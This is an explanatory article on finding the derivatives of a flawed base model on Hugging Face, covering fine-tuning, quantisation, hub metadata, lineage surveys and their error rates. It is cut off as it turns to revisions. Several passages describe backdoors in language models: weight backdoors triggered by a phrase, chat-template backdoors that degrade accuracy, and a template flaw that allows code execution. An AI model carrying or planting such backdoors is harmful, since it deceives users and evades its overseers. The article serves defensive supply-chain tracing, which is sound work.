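# Finding the models affected by a flaw in their base model

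## What counts as a derivative, and what a disclosed flaw leaves to be found

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set by training. A language model has billions of them. Training a model from scratch takes so much data and computing power that most people who want their own model start from weights someone else has published. The published model is their base model, and what they make from its weights is a derivative. Both are usually on a model hub, a website for uploading and downloading models. The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face.

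Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the page of every public model on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. They counted 1,817,398 models, of which 540,838 had a stated parent. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 32,497 derivatives, counting only those whose makers said where they came from. If a researcher disclosed a security flaw in Qwen1.5-0.5B, Alibaba could correct its own files, but most of the derivatives would stay as they are. A program that uses a software library can usually switch to the repaired version, but most derivatives contain their own altered copies of the flawed weights.

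### What each operation does to the weights

Full fine-tuning continues training the model on new data. It can change any weight, though most change little. It replaces each of the model's matrices (tables of numbers) W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W, so the new files are as large as the old ones.

An adapter achieves a similar result with far fewer new numbers. In the most common kind, LoRA, the maker leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the running model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Some makers upload only B and A, so anyone who runs the adapter must also load the base model, flaw included. Others add BA into W before publishing, and the result looks like a full fine-tune.

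Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on a smaller machine. The 31-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 4 needs 62 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 17 to 20 GB at 4 bits, according to *Gemma 4*, Unsloth's guide to running the models. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, picks a step size for each block and rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.31 becomes six steps, or 0.30, and a weight of −0.12 becomes minus two steps, or −0.10. Nearly every weight changes slightly, and the model needs no further training.

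Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers. Format conversion stores the same weights in a different file layout, so the file's hash, a checksum that changes with any change to the file, no longer matches the original's. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. It does not copy any weights, so the resulting model is not a derivative in this sense.

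Of the stated derivatives that Chen and colleagues counted, 79% were fine-tunes or adapters, 19% were quantised models and 2% were merges. Hugging Face has labels for only these four types, and none for pruning or plain conversion.

These operations can also be applied one after another. NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the models with Qwen base weights. This chain of weight derivation is called the model's lineage, and here it runs through three companies. The model's name doesn't mention the two besides NVIDIA.

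### Where the flaw sits

A model download contains weights and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model processes. It usually also contains a chat template, a short program that lays out a conversation in the format the model learned in training. A flaw can be in any of these or in the software that opens the files, and its location determines which derivatives are at risk.

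Suppose someone trained a base model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, and it is stored in the model's weights. Every operation described above can pass it on, and a new tokenizer or template does not remove it. Further training may or may not remove it. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately constructed backdoors survived fine-tuning, but add that these experiments do not show that every trait survives every change.

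A tokenizer flaw spreads differently. The Hugging Face version of the tokenizer for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, by the French company Mistral AI, had a wrong rule for splitting text, so that "The" inside single quotation marks came out as "T" and "he". Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* puts the discrepancy at less than 1% of tokens. The flaw affected anyone who fine-tuned the model with that tokenizer before the fix, but not those who used Mistral's own tokenizer library. So two derivatives made from the same files, on the same day and by the same operation, could differ in whether the flaw affected them.

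Model families can also share a tokenizer without sharing any weights. Cisco, the networking company, gives StableLM and Pythia as an example in presenting its tool for comparing models. A flaw in their tokenizer could affect both, but a search by weight lineage from either family would miss the other. It is just as easy to flag too many models. In the Mistral thread, one user complained of seeing the warning about the faulty rule thousands of times while loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, with no Mistral model in use.

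Gemma 4's bugs were in its template. A correction on the model's Hugging Face page lists several, including one that printed missing values as Python's "None" where the format required "null". The correction changed no weights. But many people run Gemma 4 from GGUF files, which pack quantised weights, tokenizer settings and the template into one file, and a GGUF file made before the correction keeps the old template until someone replaces it. The uploader danielhanchen added an official template update to a conversion of the 31B model on 18 July 2026 (danielhanchen, 2026) and to one of the 12B model on 24 July (danielhanchen, 2026). Users who had already downloaded either file had to download it again or override the template themselves.

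People can also misjudge where a flaw sits. In *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the opening post described a model that garbled its tool calls (requests to outside programs). Among other repairs, the post offered an adapter trained to prevent the errors, which reduced them but didn't eliminate them. According to a reply, the more likely cause was the templates and the programs that convert tool calls between formats. The thread ended with a report that a new version of vLLM, a program for serving models, had fixed the problem. Searching Gemma's descendants for bad weights would have missed it.

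An attacker can also put a backdoor in the template. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the templates of eighteen models. When a trigger phrase appeared, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average; without it they behaved normally. The weights were unchanged, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. In such a case the base model is sound, and only copies of the altered upload are at risk. Comparing templates looks feasible, because Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

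A model's ancestry hardly matters when the flaw is in the code that loads it. Fogel and colleagues cite CVE-2024-34359, a publicly catalogued flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. The library ran chat templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could execute any code on the user's machine. Anyone who opened a file containing such a template with an unpatched version was at risk, whatever model the file held. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) list a more recent patch, dated 6 November 2026, that hardened the template sandbox in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library. Pickle, an older file format, poses a related danger because it can run code as it loads. Converting the file to a format that holds only numbers removes that danger but does nothing about a backdoor in the weights.

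### Three questions, and three kinds of descendant

After a disclosure, someone has to find out which models descend from the flawed revision, which of them still have the flaw, and who uses them. A revision is one exact state of a model's files. The exact revision matters because a publisher may have replaced the files several times under one name, and only some revisions may be flawed.

A model is a candidate if some evidence links it to the flawed base, but it counts as affected only once a test has shown the flaw in it. Some candidates will turn out clean because later training removed the flaw. Other models will have the flaw even though they share no ancestor with the flawed base. For instance, Meta trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B separately, so neither descends from the other, but a fault in training data that both used could have put the same bad behaviour into each.

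The scope of the flaw, which security people often call its blast radius, includes the affected models, their deployments and their users. A thousand affected uploads that nobody runs may matter less than one inside a popular product. Chen and colleagues found that the 31% of models on the hub with a known parent or child accounted for 88% of downloads, though download counts don't measure how many people use a model.

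How hard a derivative is to find depends mainly on what its maker disclosed. A declared derivative has a public record that lists its parent, so it can be found by reading that record. An undeclared derivative is also public, but its record lists no parent or the wrong one. Cisco warns that a developer can describe a modified copy of another model as trained from scratch. Even then, the weights are available for comparison.

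A private derivative has no published weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model partly on the open model Kimi 2.5, according to Cisco, and customers can use it only through Cursor's products. There must be many more private derivatives at companies that downloaded a model and fine-tuned it for their own use. Those companies may not be able to help much, because they rarely keep records of how they alter models after download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

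### Descent as a fact, resemblance as a clue

Reviewers can disagree about whether one model derives from another. To settle such cases, Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution in 2026. Its central rule is that two models are linked only if one's trained weights came from the other's through an unbroken causal chain of derivation steps. Any of five conditions creates a link: training that starts from another model's trained weights, distillation from a teacher model, mechanical transformation (quantisation, pruning, merging or conversion), an identical copy, or any sequence of these. Cisco spells out the five conditions as nine mechanisms.

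Distillation differs from the others in that list because no weights pass from teacher to student. Cisco still counts it, so its "provenance" is broader than lineage in the strict sense of copied weights. Cisco does not count training on another model's synthetic data alone. Distillation and this kind of training can be hard to tell apart in practice, and for a flaw search the label matters less than whether the behaviour transferred.

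Cisco also lists eight kinds of similarity that do not count as a link between models. For example, Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer as Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch, so it doesn't count as linked. Cisco likewise doesn't treat models as linked just because they are different sizes in one family, were trained separately from the same random seed, or share a vocabulary.

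Chang and colleagues, writing for Cisco and the company VAIL, distinguish a model's provenance from its similarity to other models. Provenance is a matter of whether one model was in fact derived from another. A fingerprint, meaning a compact summary of a model's weights or responses, is a signal for detecting derivation, and it comes in degrees. Their data on the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on its own base weights illustrate the difference. For each of these models, they looked up the most similar models in a catalogue. When they compared behaviour, 20.4% of these neighbours were Qwen models, against 14.9% of the catalogue as a whole. When they compared weights, using a second catalogue, the shares were 11.9% and 12.0%. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain a likeness in behaviour without a likeness in weights, though the researchers cannot rule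 out differences between the two catalogues as the cause.

To label a pair of models as linked, Cisco requires official documentation, a check of the weight files, or authoritative outside analysis. It counts doubtful pairs as independent, reasoning that a false link leads directly to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, while manual review and audits will catch a missed one. That default is sensible in a licence dispute but poor in a search for a flaw, where an extra candidate requires one more test and a missed derivative stays in service. Such a search should include doubtful pairs in the list of candidates and mark them as doubtful.

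### Measuring a search

The length of that list depends on the method's error rates. Suppose 100 models in a collection of 1,000 derive from the flawed base, and a method lists 90 models as derivatives, 72 correctly and 18 incorrectly. Its precision, the share of listed links that are correct, is 72 out of 90, or 80%. Its recall, the share of true links that it lists, is 72 out of 100, or 72%. Its false positive rate, the share of unrelated models that it lists, is 18 out of 900, or 2%.

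If the same method is used on a hub of 1.8 million models that contains the same 100 derivatives, its 2% false positive rate means it will wrongly list about 36,000 models alongside the 72 right ones. Precision drops from 80% to 0.2%, even though recall and the false positive rate have not changed.

Stated parents on model pages have the opposite weakness. In a sample of frequently downloaded text models, Chen and colleagues estimated that 97% of the stated links were correct (precision) and that they covered 69% of the actual links (recall). Cisco tested its comparison tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and got four wrong, all of them related pairs that had undergone drastic changes. That is a good result, but 56 unrelated pairs are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A tool that wrongly matched 5% of unrelated pairs would still get all 56 right about one time in eighteen,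 and across all of Hugging Face, that error rate would produce some 90,000 false leads.

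## What model hubs record about ancestry

The easiest evidence to get about a model's ancestry is what its uploader wrote about it. On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. Most repositories contain a model card, a text file that the site displays as the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models it examined.

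### How a model's page records its parent

A model card can begin with a block of labelled fields. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader enters the parent model's identifier in the base_model field. The identifier consists of an account name and a model name, such as Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B, and does not specify a revision. The maker of a merged model enters a list of parents.

The site's software then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised version or a merge, and the uploader can correct the result in a second field, base_model_relation. This label is less dependable than the parent's name. Chen and colleagues cite mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B, which is labelled "fine-tune" but is only a format conversion. It is therefore safer to follow all four relations than only those in which a particular flaw is expected to survive.

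The site turns these fields into searchable tags. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gets one tag with the parent alone, base_model:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B, and another that includes the relation, base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B. Both tags refer only to the immediate parent. Another field, new_version, links a model to its successor, but it is not evidence of descent because the maker may have trained the successor from scratch.

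Adapters often have a second record, a configuration file that specifies which base the loading software should fetch. If the card is blank, this file may still identify the parent, but the entry can be a path to a folder on the maker's computer, which doesn't help anyone else.

The card's ordinary text is a third place to look. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 models with known parents, using cards without their structured fields. The first model identifier in the remaining text was the correct parent in 54% of cases. These identifiers are useful leads, but someone has to check each one because a card may mention a model only to compare scores with it.

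A model's recorded ancestry can change after its release. In *Add base_model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding the `base_model` field to another user's model card, and the owner accepted. A derivative with no recorded parent on the day a flaw is disclosed may therefore have one recorded a month later.

### Walking from a base to its descendants

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to illustrate how the hub's records connect. Five models from that illustration are enough to show how the search for affected models works.

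| Model | Recorded parent | Recorded relation | Steps from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | none | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tune | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-GGUF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | quantised | 2 |
| Eagle2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and SigLIP2, among others | merge | 2 |
| SigLIP2 | none in this example | none | not a descendant |

The first request is for every model whose tags list Qwen2.5-7B as its parent, and it returns the Instruct model. A second request, for models whose parent is the Instruct model, returns the GGUF file and Eagle2.5-8B, which are grandchildren of the flawed base. Requests for the children of those two return nothing, so the search ends with three candidates, only one of which came from the first request.

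NVIDIA built Eagle2.5-8B from SigLIP2, an image model from Google, and a Qwen language model. Eagle2.5-8B probably has the label "merge" because it has several parents, since the weights of two such different networks can't be averaged. The search only goes from parent to child, so SigLIP2 stays off the list. The Qwen part may have the flaw, but nothing in these records suggests that SigLIP2 does.

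Computer scientists call this procedure breadth-first search. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) uses it to find everything downstream of a chosen model, and also runs it backwards, from a model to its parents and their parents. The backward search is the quicker way for a company to check a single model it already uses. In either direction, the program should keep a list of the models it has visited. If a merge combines two fine-tunes of the same base, two routes lead from the base to the merge, and without the list the program would count the merge twice.

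The list_models function, documented in Hugging Face's *Search the Hub*, accepts tags as filters and so can make each request. Judging by the field names in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, the hub can also return a count of a model's children, and comparing that count with the list would show whether any were missing. People who don't want to write a program can use the Model Tree filter described in Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), which lists all models with one type of relation. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* finds the children of a given base model. The *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer* also counts indirect descendants, but stops after ten rounds.

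For a large family, it is easier to copy the records of the whole hub and search the copy. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes requesting the list of models 1,000 at a time and following the link to the next page until the last one. On 28 February 2026, this method found 2,669,509 public models. Laufer and colleagues' records for 1.86 million models took up around 500 MB without the model cards, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Each record lists a model's parents, so a program has to reverse the links before it can look up a parent's children.

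A dated copy also lets an investigator restore links that are lost when an uploader later deletes a model. If Alibaba removed the Instruct model, the GGUF file and Eagle2.5-8B would still have it as their recorded parent, but no record would connect it to Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues took weekly snapshots from March to July 2025 and found that uploaders deleted an average of 127 base models a week, which left 528 downstream models untraceable.

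New uploads are a larger problem than deletions for keeping a list current. Rahman and colleagues counted about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day between 25 June and 15 July 2025. They update their data by comparing each day's list of model identifiers with the last. This would miss a parent added later to an existing model's card, so a search for affected models should also reread cards that have changed.

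### Four surveys of the same hub

Researchers have mapped the entire hub this way at least four times since mid-2025. Their counts of derivatives vary, partly because they used different methods to collect the links.

| Survey | Date of data | Models examined | Derivatives with a recorded parent | Where the links came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 June 2025 | 1,817,398 | 540,838 | card fields |
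| Rahman and colleagues | 30 June 2025 | about 1.8 million | 305,636 | hub records, filtered listings, card text |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | not compared here | tags |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 2,556,240 | 750,495 before cleaning | tags, then adapter files, then card fields |

The first two surveys are five days apart, yet one includes 235,000 more derivatives than the other. Their counts of quantised models (100,564 and 98,143) and merges (12,799 and 13,028) are close. Almost all of the difference is in fine-tunes and adapters, of which Chen and colleagues counted 427,475 and Rahman and colleagues counted 194,465.

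The gap matters for individual searches. Chen and colleagues found 13,725 models in the family of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, including the base itself, while Rahman and colleagues found 7,544. Qwen1.5-0.5B has the largest family in the first survey but isn't among the ten largest in the second, where the tenth has only 3,118 models. One possible cause is a limit on the length of the lists that Rahman and colleagues collected. In their table of models by training source, five of the entries for Mistral-v0.1 and TinyLlama are exactly 300, which would be unlikely without such a limit. Anyone repeating the exercise should check that their program reads every page of results.

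Wei and colleagues looked for each model's parent first in its tags, then, if no tag was usable, in the adapter's configuration file, and finally in the model card's own fields. They found a parent for about 29% of models, compared with 30% in Chen and colleagues' survey seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because the hub had changed between the two surveys, but it does not suggest that the extra fields identify parents for many more models.

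Wei and colleagues wanted to study how types of derivation differ, so they dropped links whose type they could not determine, along with self-links and other anomalies. This reduced the network from 750,495 models to 685,139. Dropping links of unknown type would be a mistake in a search for affected models, because a model whose record lists the flawed base as its parent is a candidate even if nobody knows how it was derived.

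All four surveys cover Hugging Face. Tracing a model's derivatives through the site's records finds only those hosted there, so derivatives on other hubs need a separate search. In July 2025, Rahman and colleagues also tried their method on Kaggle, a data science site with its own model hub. They could collect usable records for 2,640 models there, of which 59 were base models.

### Small families, large families and long chains

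The amount of work a disclosure creates depends on which base model it concerns. Chen and colleagues grouped the models into clusters, each containing a base with no recorded parent and all its descendants. Of the 25,184 clusters, 80.2% had five models or fewer and 88.4% had ten or fewer. One person could write to every uploader in a cluster this small in an afternoon. But 117 clusters had more than 1,000 models each.

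The ten largest clusters add up to 182,854 models, or 32% of all models with a recorded relation. Chen and colleagues give about 31%, but their total of 173,593 covers only the nine largest. The larger total counts some merges more than once, because a merge belongs to the cluster of each of its ancestors. Even so, a flaw in one of a few base models would produce thousands of candidates.

Families of similar size can have very different shapes. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants in Laufer and colleagues' data, but only 18 were direct children, and two of those had children of their own. A search for direct children would have missed the other 128 models. In Chen and colleagues' survey, Llama-3.1-8B was not among the ten bases with the most direct children. The tenth had 3,997, so at least 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's family must have been two or more steps away. By contrast, almost all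 of Qwen1.5-0.5B's cluster were direct children (32,497 of 32,554).

The longest line of descent that Chen and colleagues found ran for 40 steps, from Cohere's c4ai-command-r-v01 to a model called command-r-1-layer. The records label every step a fine-tune, but the name suggests that someone was removing layers one at a time. If so, the layers that a flaw in the original weights depended on may have been gone well before the end of the chain.

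Such depth is less common than the raw totals suggest. Chen and colleagues counted 1,008,871 chains with an average length of six steps, but each chain is one route through the records, and a merged model can be reached by several routes. If two models are merged, and each was itself a merge of two others, four routes lead to the result. Few derivatives are merges, yet merging was the most common operation in 48.5% of chains. The average of six steps is therefore a poor guide to how far a typical derivative is from its base. Long chains do exist, so a search should continue until it finds no more children instead of stopping at a fixed depth.

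Another measure, the connected component, is no use for estimating the scope of a flaw. A component contains every model reachable by following the records in either direction, from parent to child or child to parent. In the five-model example, SigLIP2 and Qwen2.5-7B would be in one component because Eagle2.5-8B uses both. Wei and colleagues' largest component had 299,490 models, 43.7% of their network, and included both Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, neither of which descends from the other. A list of affected models made this way would include hundreds of thousands with no inherited connection to the flaw.

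### Automated uploads in the largest families

Qwen1.5-0.5B has 32,497 direct children, a surprising number for a small model from early 2024. Scripts appear to have created many of them. A typical example is *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1718155209*, from the account datek. Its name is the base model's identifier followed by a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, here 12 June 2024. The repository has two commits (saved changes), and the second is an upload of the whole folder made with Hugging Face's Python library. The adapter is 3.16 MB, less than half the size of the tokenizer file.

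Other accounts used the same naming pattern, including DreamGallery (*Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1718104099*), huhuhuhus (*Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1719581610*), mailoyj (*Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1722993978*) and xueyj (*Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1728053608*). These four models were uploaded between June and October 2024, and each timestamp matches the upload date. The account huhuhuhus posted another, *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1719710676*, two days after the one listed above.

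A few uploads cannot establish what share of the 32,497 came from scripts, but the family's growth is also consistent with scripted uploading. In Chen and colleagues' weekly snapshots, the Qwen1.5-0.5B cluster grew from 32,535 models to 32,560 in 17 weeks. Over the same period, the cluster of FLUX.1-dev, a popular image generator, grew from 22,725 to 32,796, while those of Qwen1.5-1.8B and Google's Gemma-2b shrank slightly. People were still building on FLUX.1-dev, but the other three families appear to come from a burst of uploads that had ended.

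Payment is one possible motive. FLock rewards people with digital tokens for training models. Its *Training Node Guide* provides a script that fetches a task, fine-tunes Gemma-2b, uploads the result to the user's Hugging Face account and submits it. Scripts like this could produce thousands of derivatives of one base that nobody intended to use. FLock's script does not explain the Qwen uploads, because it merges the adapter into the base before uploading, while the datek repository contains only an adapter.

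Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen1.5-1.8B and Gemma-2b together had 86,869 direct children, 16% of the derivatives that Chen and colleagues counted. If most of these are automated, the size of the hub's largest families overstates how many people have built on those bases. These derivatives still count as files at risk, because even an automated adapter runs on top of the base, including any flaw in it.

Such uploads should therefore stay on the candidate list, but they don't all need testing at once. An investigator can group them by account, naming pattern and file size, test a sample from each group, and spend the remaining time on models people are more likely to use. Repackaged files should stay on the list too, although a count meant to measure popularity can reasonably exclude them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how people use open language models, leaves copies in GGUF and MLX (another format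 for running models locally) out of its derivative counts so that they don't inflate the number of fine-tunes.

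## How much ancestry the records miss

A search of Hugging Face's records finds only the derivatives whose makers recorded a parent model. To estimate how many others exist, someone has to trace the origins of models with no recorded parent by other means. Chen and colleagues did this by hand for a sample of popular models, and their counts can be used to estimate roughly how many derivatives a search misses.

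### A hand check of 378 models

Researchers sampled 378 models from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models on Hugging Face (24,686 models). Two of them reviewed each model separately, using developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond chance, was 0.921 out of a possible 1.

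| Recorded parent | What the reviewers found | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The record is correct | 172 |
| Yes | The record is wrong | 5 |
| No | The model is a derivative | 79 |
| No | The model is not a derivative | 122 |

Precision is therefore 97.2% (172/177), and recall is 68.5% (172/(172 + 79)). Recorded parents are nearly always correct, but almost a third of the derivatives have no recorded parent.

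The five errors may matter even less. All were in links labelled as fine-tunes, and one of the mislabelled models that Chen and colleagues describe has the right parent but the wrong type of relation, which is harmless in a search for a flaw. If all five errors were like this, precision would be 100% and recall 69.1%.

Suppose the records list 1,000 derivatives of a flawed base model. At 97.2% precision, about 972 of them are real. If recall is 68.5%, the true total is 972 ÷ 0.685, or about 1,420, and the list misses about 450 derivatives. The sample had only 251 true derivatives, so sampling error alone could put recall anywhere from about 63% to 74%, and the true total anywhere from roughly 1,300 to 1,550.

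### Why 1,418 is probably too low

The reviewers relied mainly on documentation. If a maker hid a model's origin everywhere, not just on Hugging Face, the reviewers would probably have counted the model among the 122 that are not derivatives. Their high agreement doesn't rule out this error, because both would have missed the model's origin.

The sample also came from the most popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that only 97,940 of 2,942,466 public models had more than 100 downloads. Less popular models seem to have poorer records. In the audited sample, 47% of models had a recorded parent, compared with about 30% across the whole hub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost the same figure for the hub, 29.6% of 1,922,385 models.

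Two thirds of the audited models were derivatives. If that were true of the whole hub, only about 44% of derivatives would have a recorded parent, and a list of 1,000 derivatives compiled from those records would represent about 2,200 in total. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, because the audit did not cover the hub's many image, speech and game-playing models.

Missing links also compound over generations, because a search from the base reaches a great-grandchild only if all three links are recorded. The 68.5% applies only to the link between a model and its immediate parent. If each link had a 68.5% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, the search would reach 47% of grandchildren and 32% of great-grandchildren. The real losses could be smaller, because some makers skip the intermediate models and record the original base as the parent.

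### The 60% figure from 2024

An earlier analysis found larger gaps. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) examined the documentation of more than 800,000 Hugging Face models to show why one might reconstruct family trees from weights alone. About 36% of the models had no model card. The researchers used Llama 3 to read the other cards, and about 35% of those had no useful information about the model's origin. Together, these two groups made up about 60% of all the models.

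The remaining 330,000 or so cards often named only the root of the family, the model at the start of the chain. Horwitz and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen cards and estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the direct parent. That is about 165,000 cards, or roughly one model in five.

This 60% isn't comparable to the 31% of derivatives that had no recorded parent in Chen and colleagues' audit, because it is a share of all models, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to record. The comparable figure from the audit is 201 out of 378, or 53%, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the different denominators. Recall can't be calculated from the 2024 analysis because nobody knows how many of the 60% were derivatives.

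The two studies differ in other ways too. Horwitz and colleagues included models of every kind and any popularity. They counted a card as informative if its ordinary text described the model's origin, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at the structured record. Horwitz and colleagues also used Llama 3 to read the cards and did not report how often it was wrong.

In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 data, 33% of models had no card, down from 36% a year earlier. Models with a card may still have little documentation, since the shortest card they found was 11 characters long.

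A card that lists the root model instead of the direct parent is a problem only if the flaw began after the root. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. If the flaw is in Qwen2.5-7B, a card that lists only that model is good enough, and the link survives even if someone deletes the models in between. But if Alibaba had introduced the flaw while making the Instruct version, a search starting from Instruct would miss every derivative of it whose card lists only Qwen2.5-7B. An investigator should then also collect the recorded children of Qwen2.5-7B that appeared after the Instruct version and mark them as doubtful candidates.

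### Why links go missing

Some makers forget to fill in the field. Chen and colleagues give the example of Google's gemma-2b-it, a fine-tune of Gemma-2b with no recorded link to it. A search from Gemma-2b would miss gemma-2b-it and any model connected to Gemma-2b only through it. It makes sense to check the base model's official variants by hand first, since there are few of them and each may have many descendants.

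Chen and colleagues also blame the short list of relation types. No label on it quite fits Qdrant/bge-small-en-v1.5-onnx-Q, which is a quantised copy of bge-small-en-v1.5 converted to the ONNX file format. The short list probably explains wrong labels better than missing parents, because an uploader can enter a parent even when no label fits. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 79 unrecorded derivatives had each cause.

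Other omissions may be deliberate. Horwitz and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can breach the licence of the original model, which gives some makers a reason to leave the field blank.

Deletions break links that were once on record. In an average week of Chen and colleagues' snapshots, uploaders removed 6,190 models. Of these, 127 were base models with 299 direct children. Including later generations, 528 models became untraceable. At that rate, about 27,000 models would become untraceable in a year, equal to 5% of the derivatives on record in June 2025. A deleted parent's name can still help trace a model's ancestry if it contains the name of an older model.

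Training data is recorded even less often than parent models. Only 7.1% of the models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* have a dataset listed. If a flaw came from a dataset, these records would do little to help find other models trained on it.

### Filling the gaps from other metadata

A repository with a blank parent field may still contain a clue to the parent. Many models come with a file of loading settings, config.json. Its _name_or_path entry, when present, often gives the name or folder of the model that the maker loaded before training. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) combined this entry with the card's structured fields and found that 93% of 317,133 language models had some text where a parent would be named.

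As with adapters' configuration files, the entry was often only a path to a folder. For PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, it was /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x. The repository's name is a better clue, since it contains the name of an existing model, bloomz-560m. After discarding entries that didn't match a model in their collection, the researchers had 150,951 parent–child pairs. Even so, config.json is worth reading for every model with a blank record, because the file is small and the software often writes the entry automatically.

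The card's text can be combined with patterns in the existing records. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* describes a test of this on the same 2,055 models as its test of card text alone. One method, TransE, gives every model a position in an abstract space and learns a typical shift from derivative to parent. It then applies that shift to a derivative's position and ranks the models nearest the result as the most likely parents. The test scored each method by mean reciprocal rank. For each model, a method earns 1 if the true parent comes first in its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these scores are then averaged.

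TransE scored 0.549, and listing the models that the card mentions, in order of appearance, scored 0.542. Putting the card's models first and TransE's suggestions after them took little computing and raised the score to 0.831, so the two methods must often succeed on different models. But every model in the test had a recorded parent, and makers who fill in that field probably write fuller cards as well. In a real search, many of the models with blank records were trained from scratch, and a method that always suggests a parent will be wrong about each of them.

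Ajibode and colleagues' method, SemFin, fills in other fields. It uses the repository's tags and the names, but not the values, of the settings in config.json. For example, a setting called quantization_config.bits suggests a quantised model. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels, and tested it on 16,579 models held back from training. It correctly identified the operation that produced the model (fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and so on) in 83.2% of cases, the licence in 74.2% and the architecture in 97.7%. An older method, which copies the most common label among the parent's other children, correctly identified the operation in 68.0% of the cases where it could produce a label.

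None of these labels identifies a missing parent. The settings are a poor guide to parentage because a derivative keeps 98.2% of its parent's setting names on average, and unrelated models with the same architecture can have the same names. The architecture label adds little, since config.json already contained it for all 317,133 models. SemFin increased the number of derivation chains with a known sequence of operations from 31,795 to 131,788 by labelling links where both the parent and the derivative were already known. It doesn't identify parents for any of the derivatives that Chen and colleagues found without a recorded parent.

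The 83.2% may also be too high for poorly documented models. The researchers took the correct answers from keywords such as "4bit" or "merged" in the settings, tags and model names, and tested SemFin only on models with all five fields they studied filled in. They then applied it to 167,089 models that had none of those keywords.

SemFin also leaves out many models. The researchers began with 1,048,575 and dropped the half that had no task label. The dropped models averaged 168 downloads, against 2,168 for the rest, so the filter disproportionately removed obscure models, which are the most likely to have blank records. The starting list may also have been incomplete. Its length is exactly the number of rows that fit below the header in an Excel sheet, and a crawl from December 2024, a month earlier, contained 1.2 million models.

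SemFin can still help an investigator decide which candidates to test first. If a flaw usually survives quantisation but often disappears in full fine-tuning, they could start with the models that SemFin labels as quantised. But about one label in six is wrong even on well-documented models, so the label is not a good enough reason to leave a candidate untested.

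## Identifying the exact revision a derivative was built from

Hugging Face's base_model field doesn't specify a revision, so a derivative's record can list the right parent without showing whether the derivative inherited a flaw.

### One name, several sets of files

Hugging Face keeps each repository's history with git, a program that tracks changes to files. Git identifies every commit by a hash, a 40-character string computed from the commit's content, so altering a commit changes its hash. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. The default branch, main, moves to each new commit. A tag such as v1.0 normally stays on the same commit, but the owner can move it.

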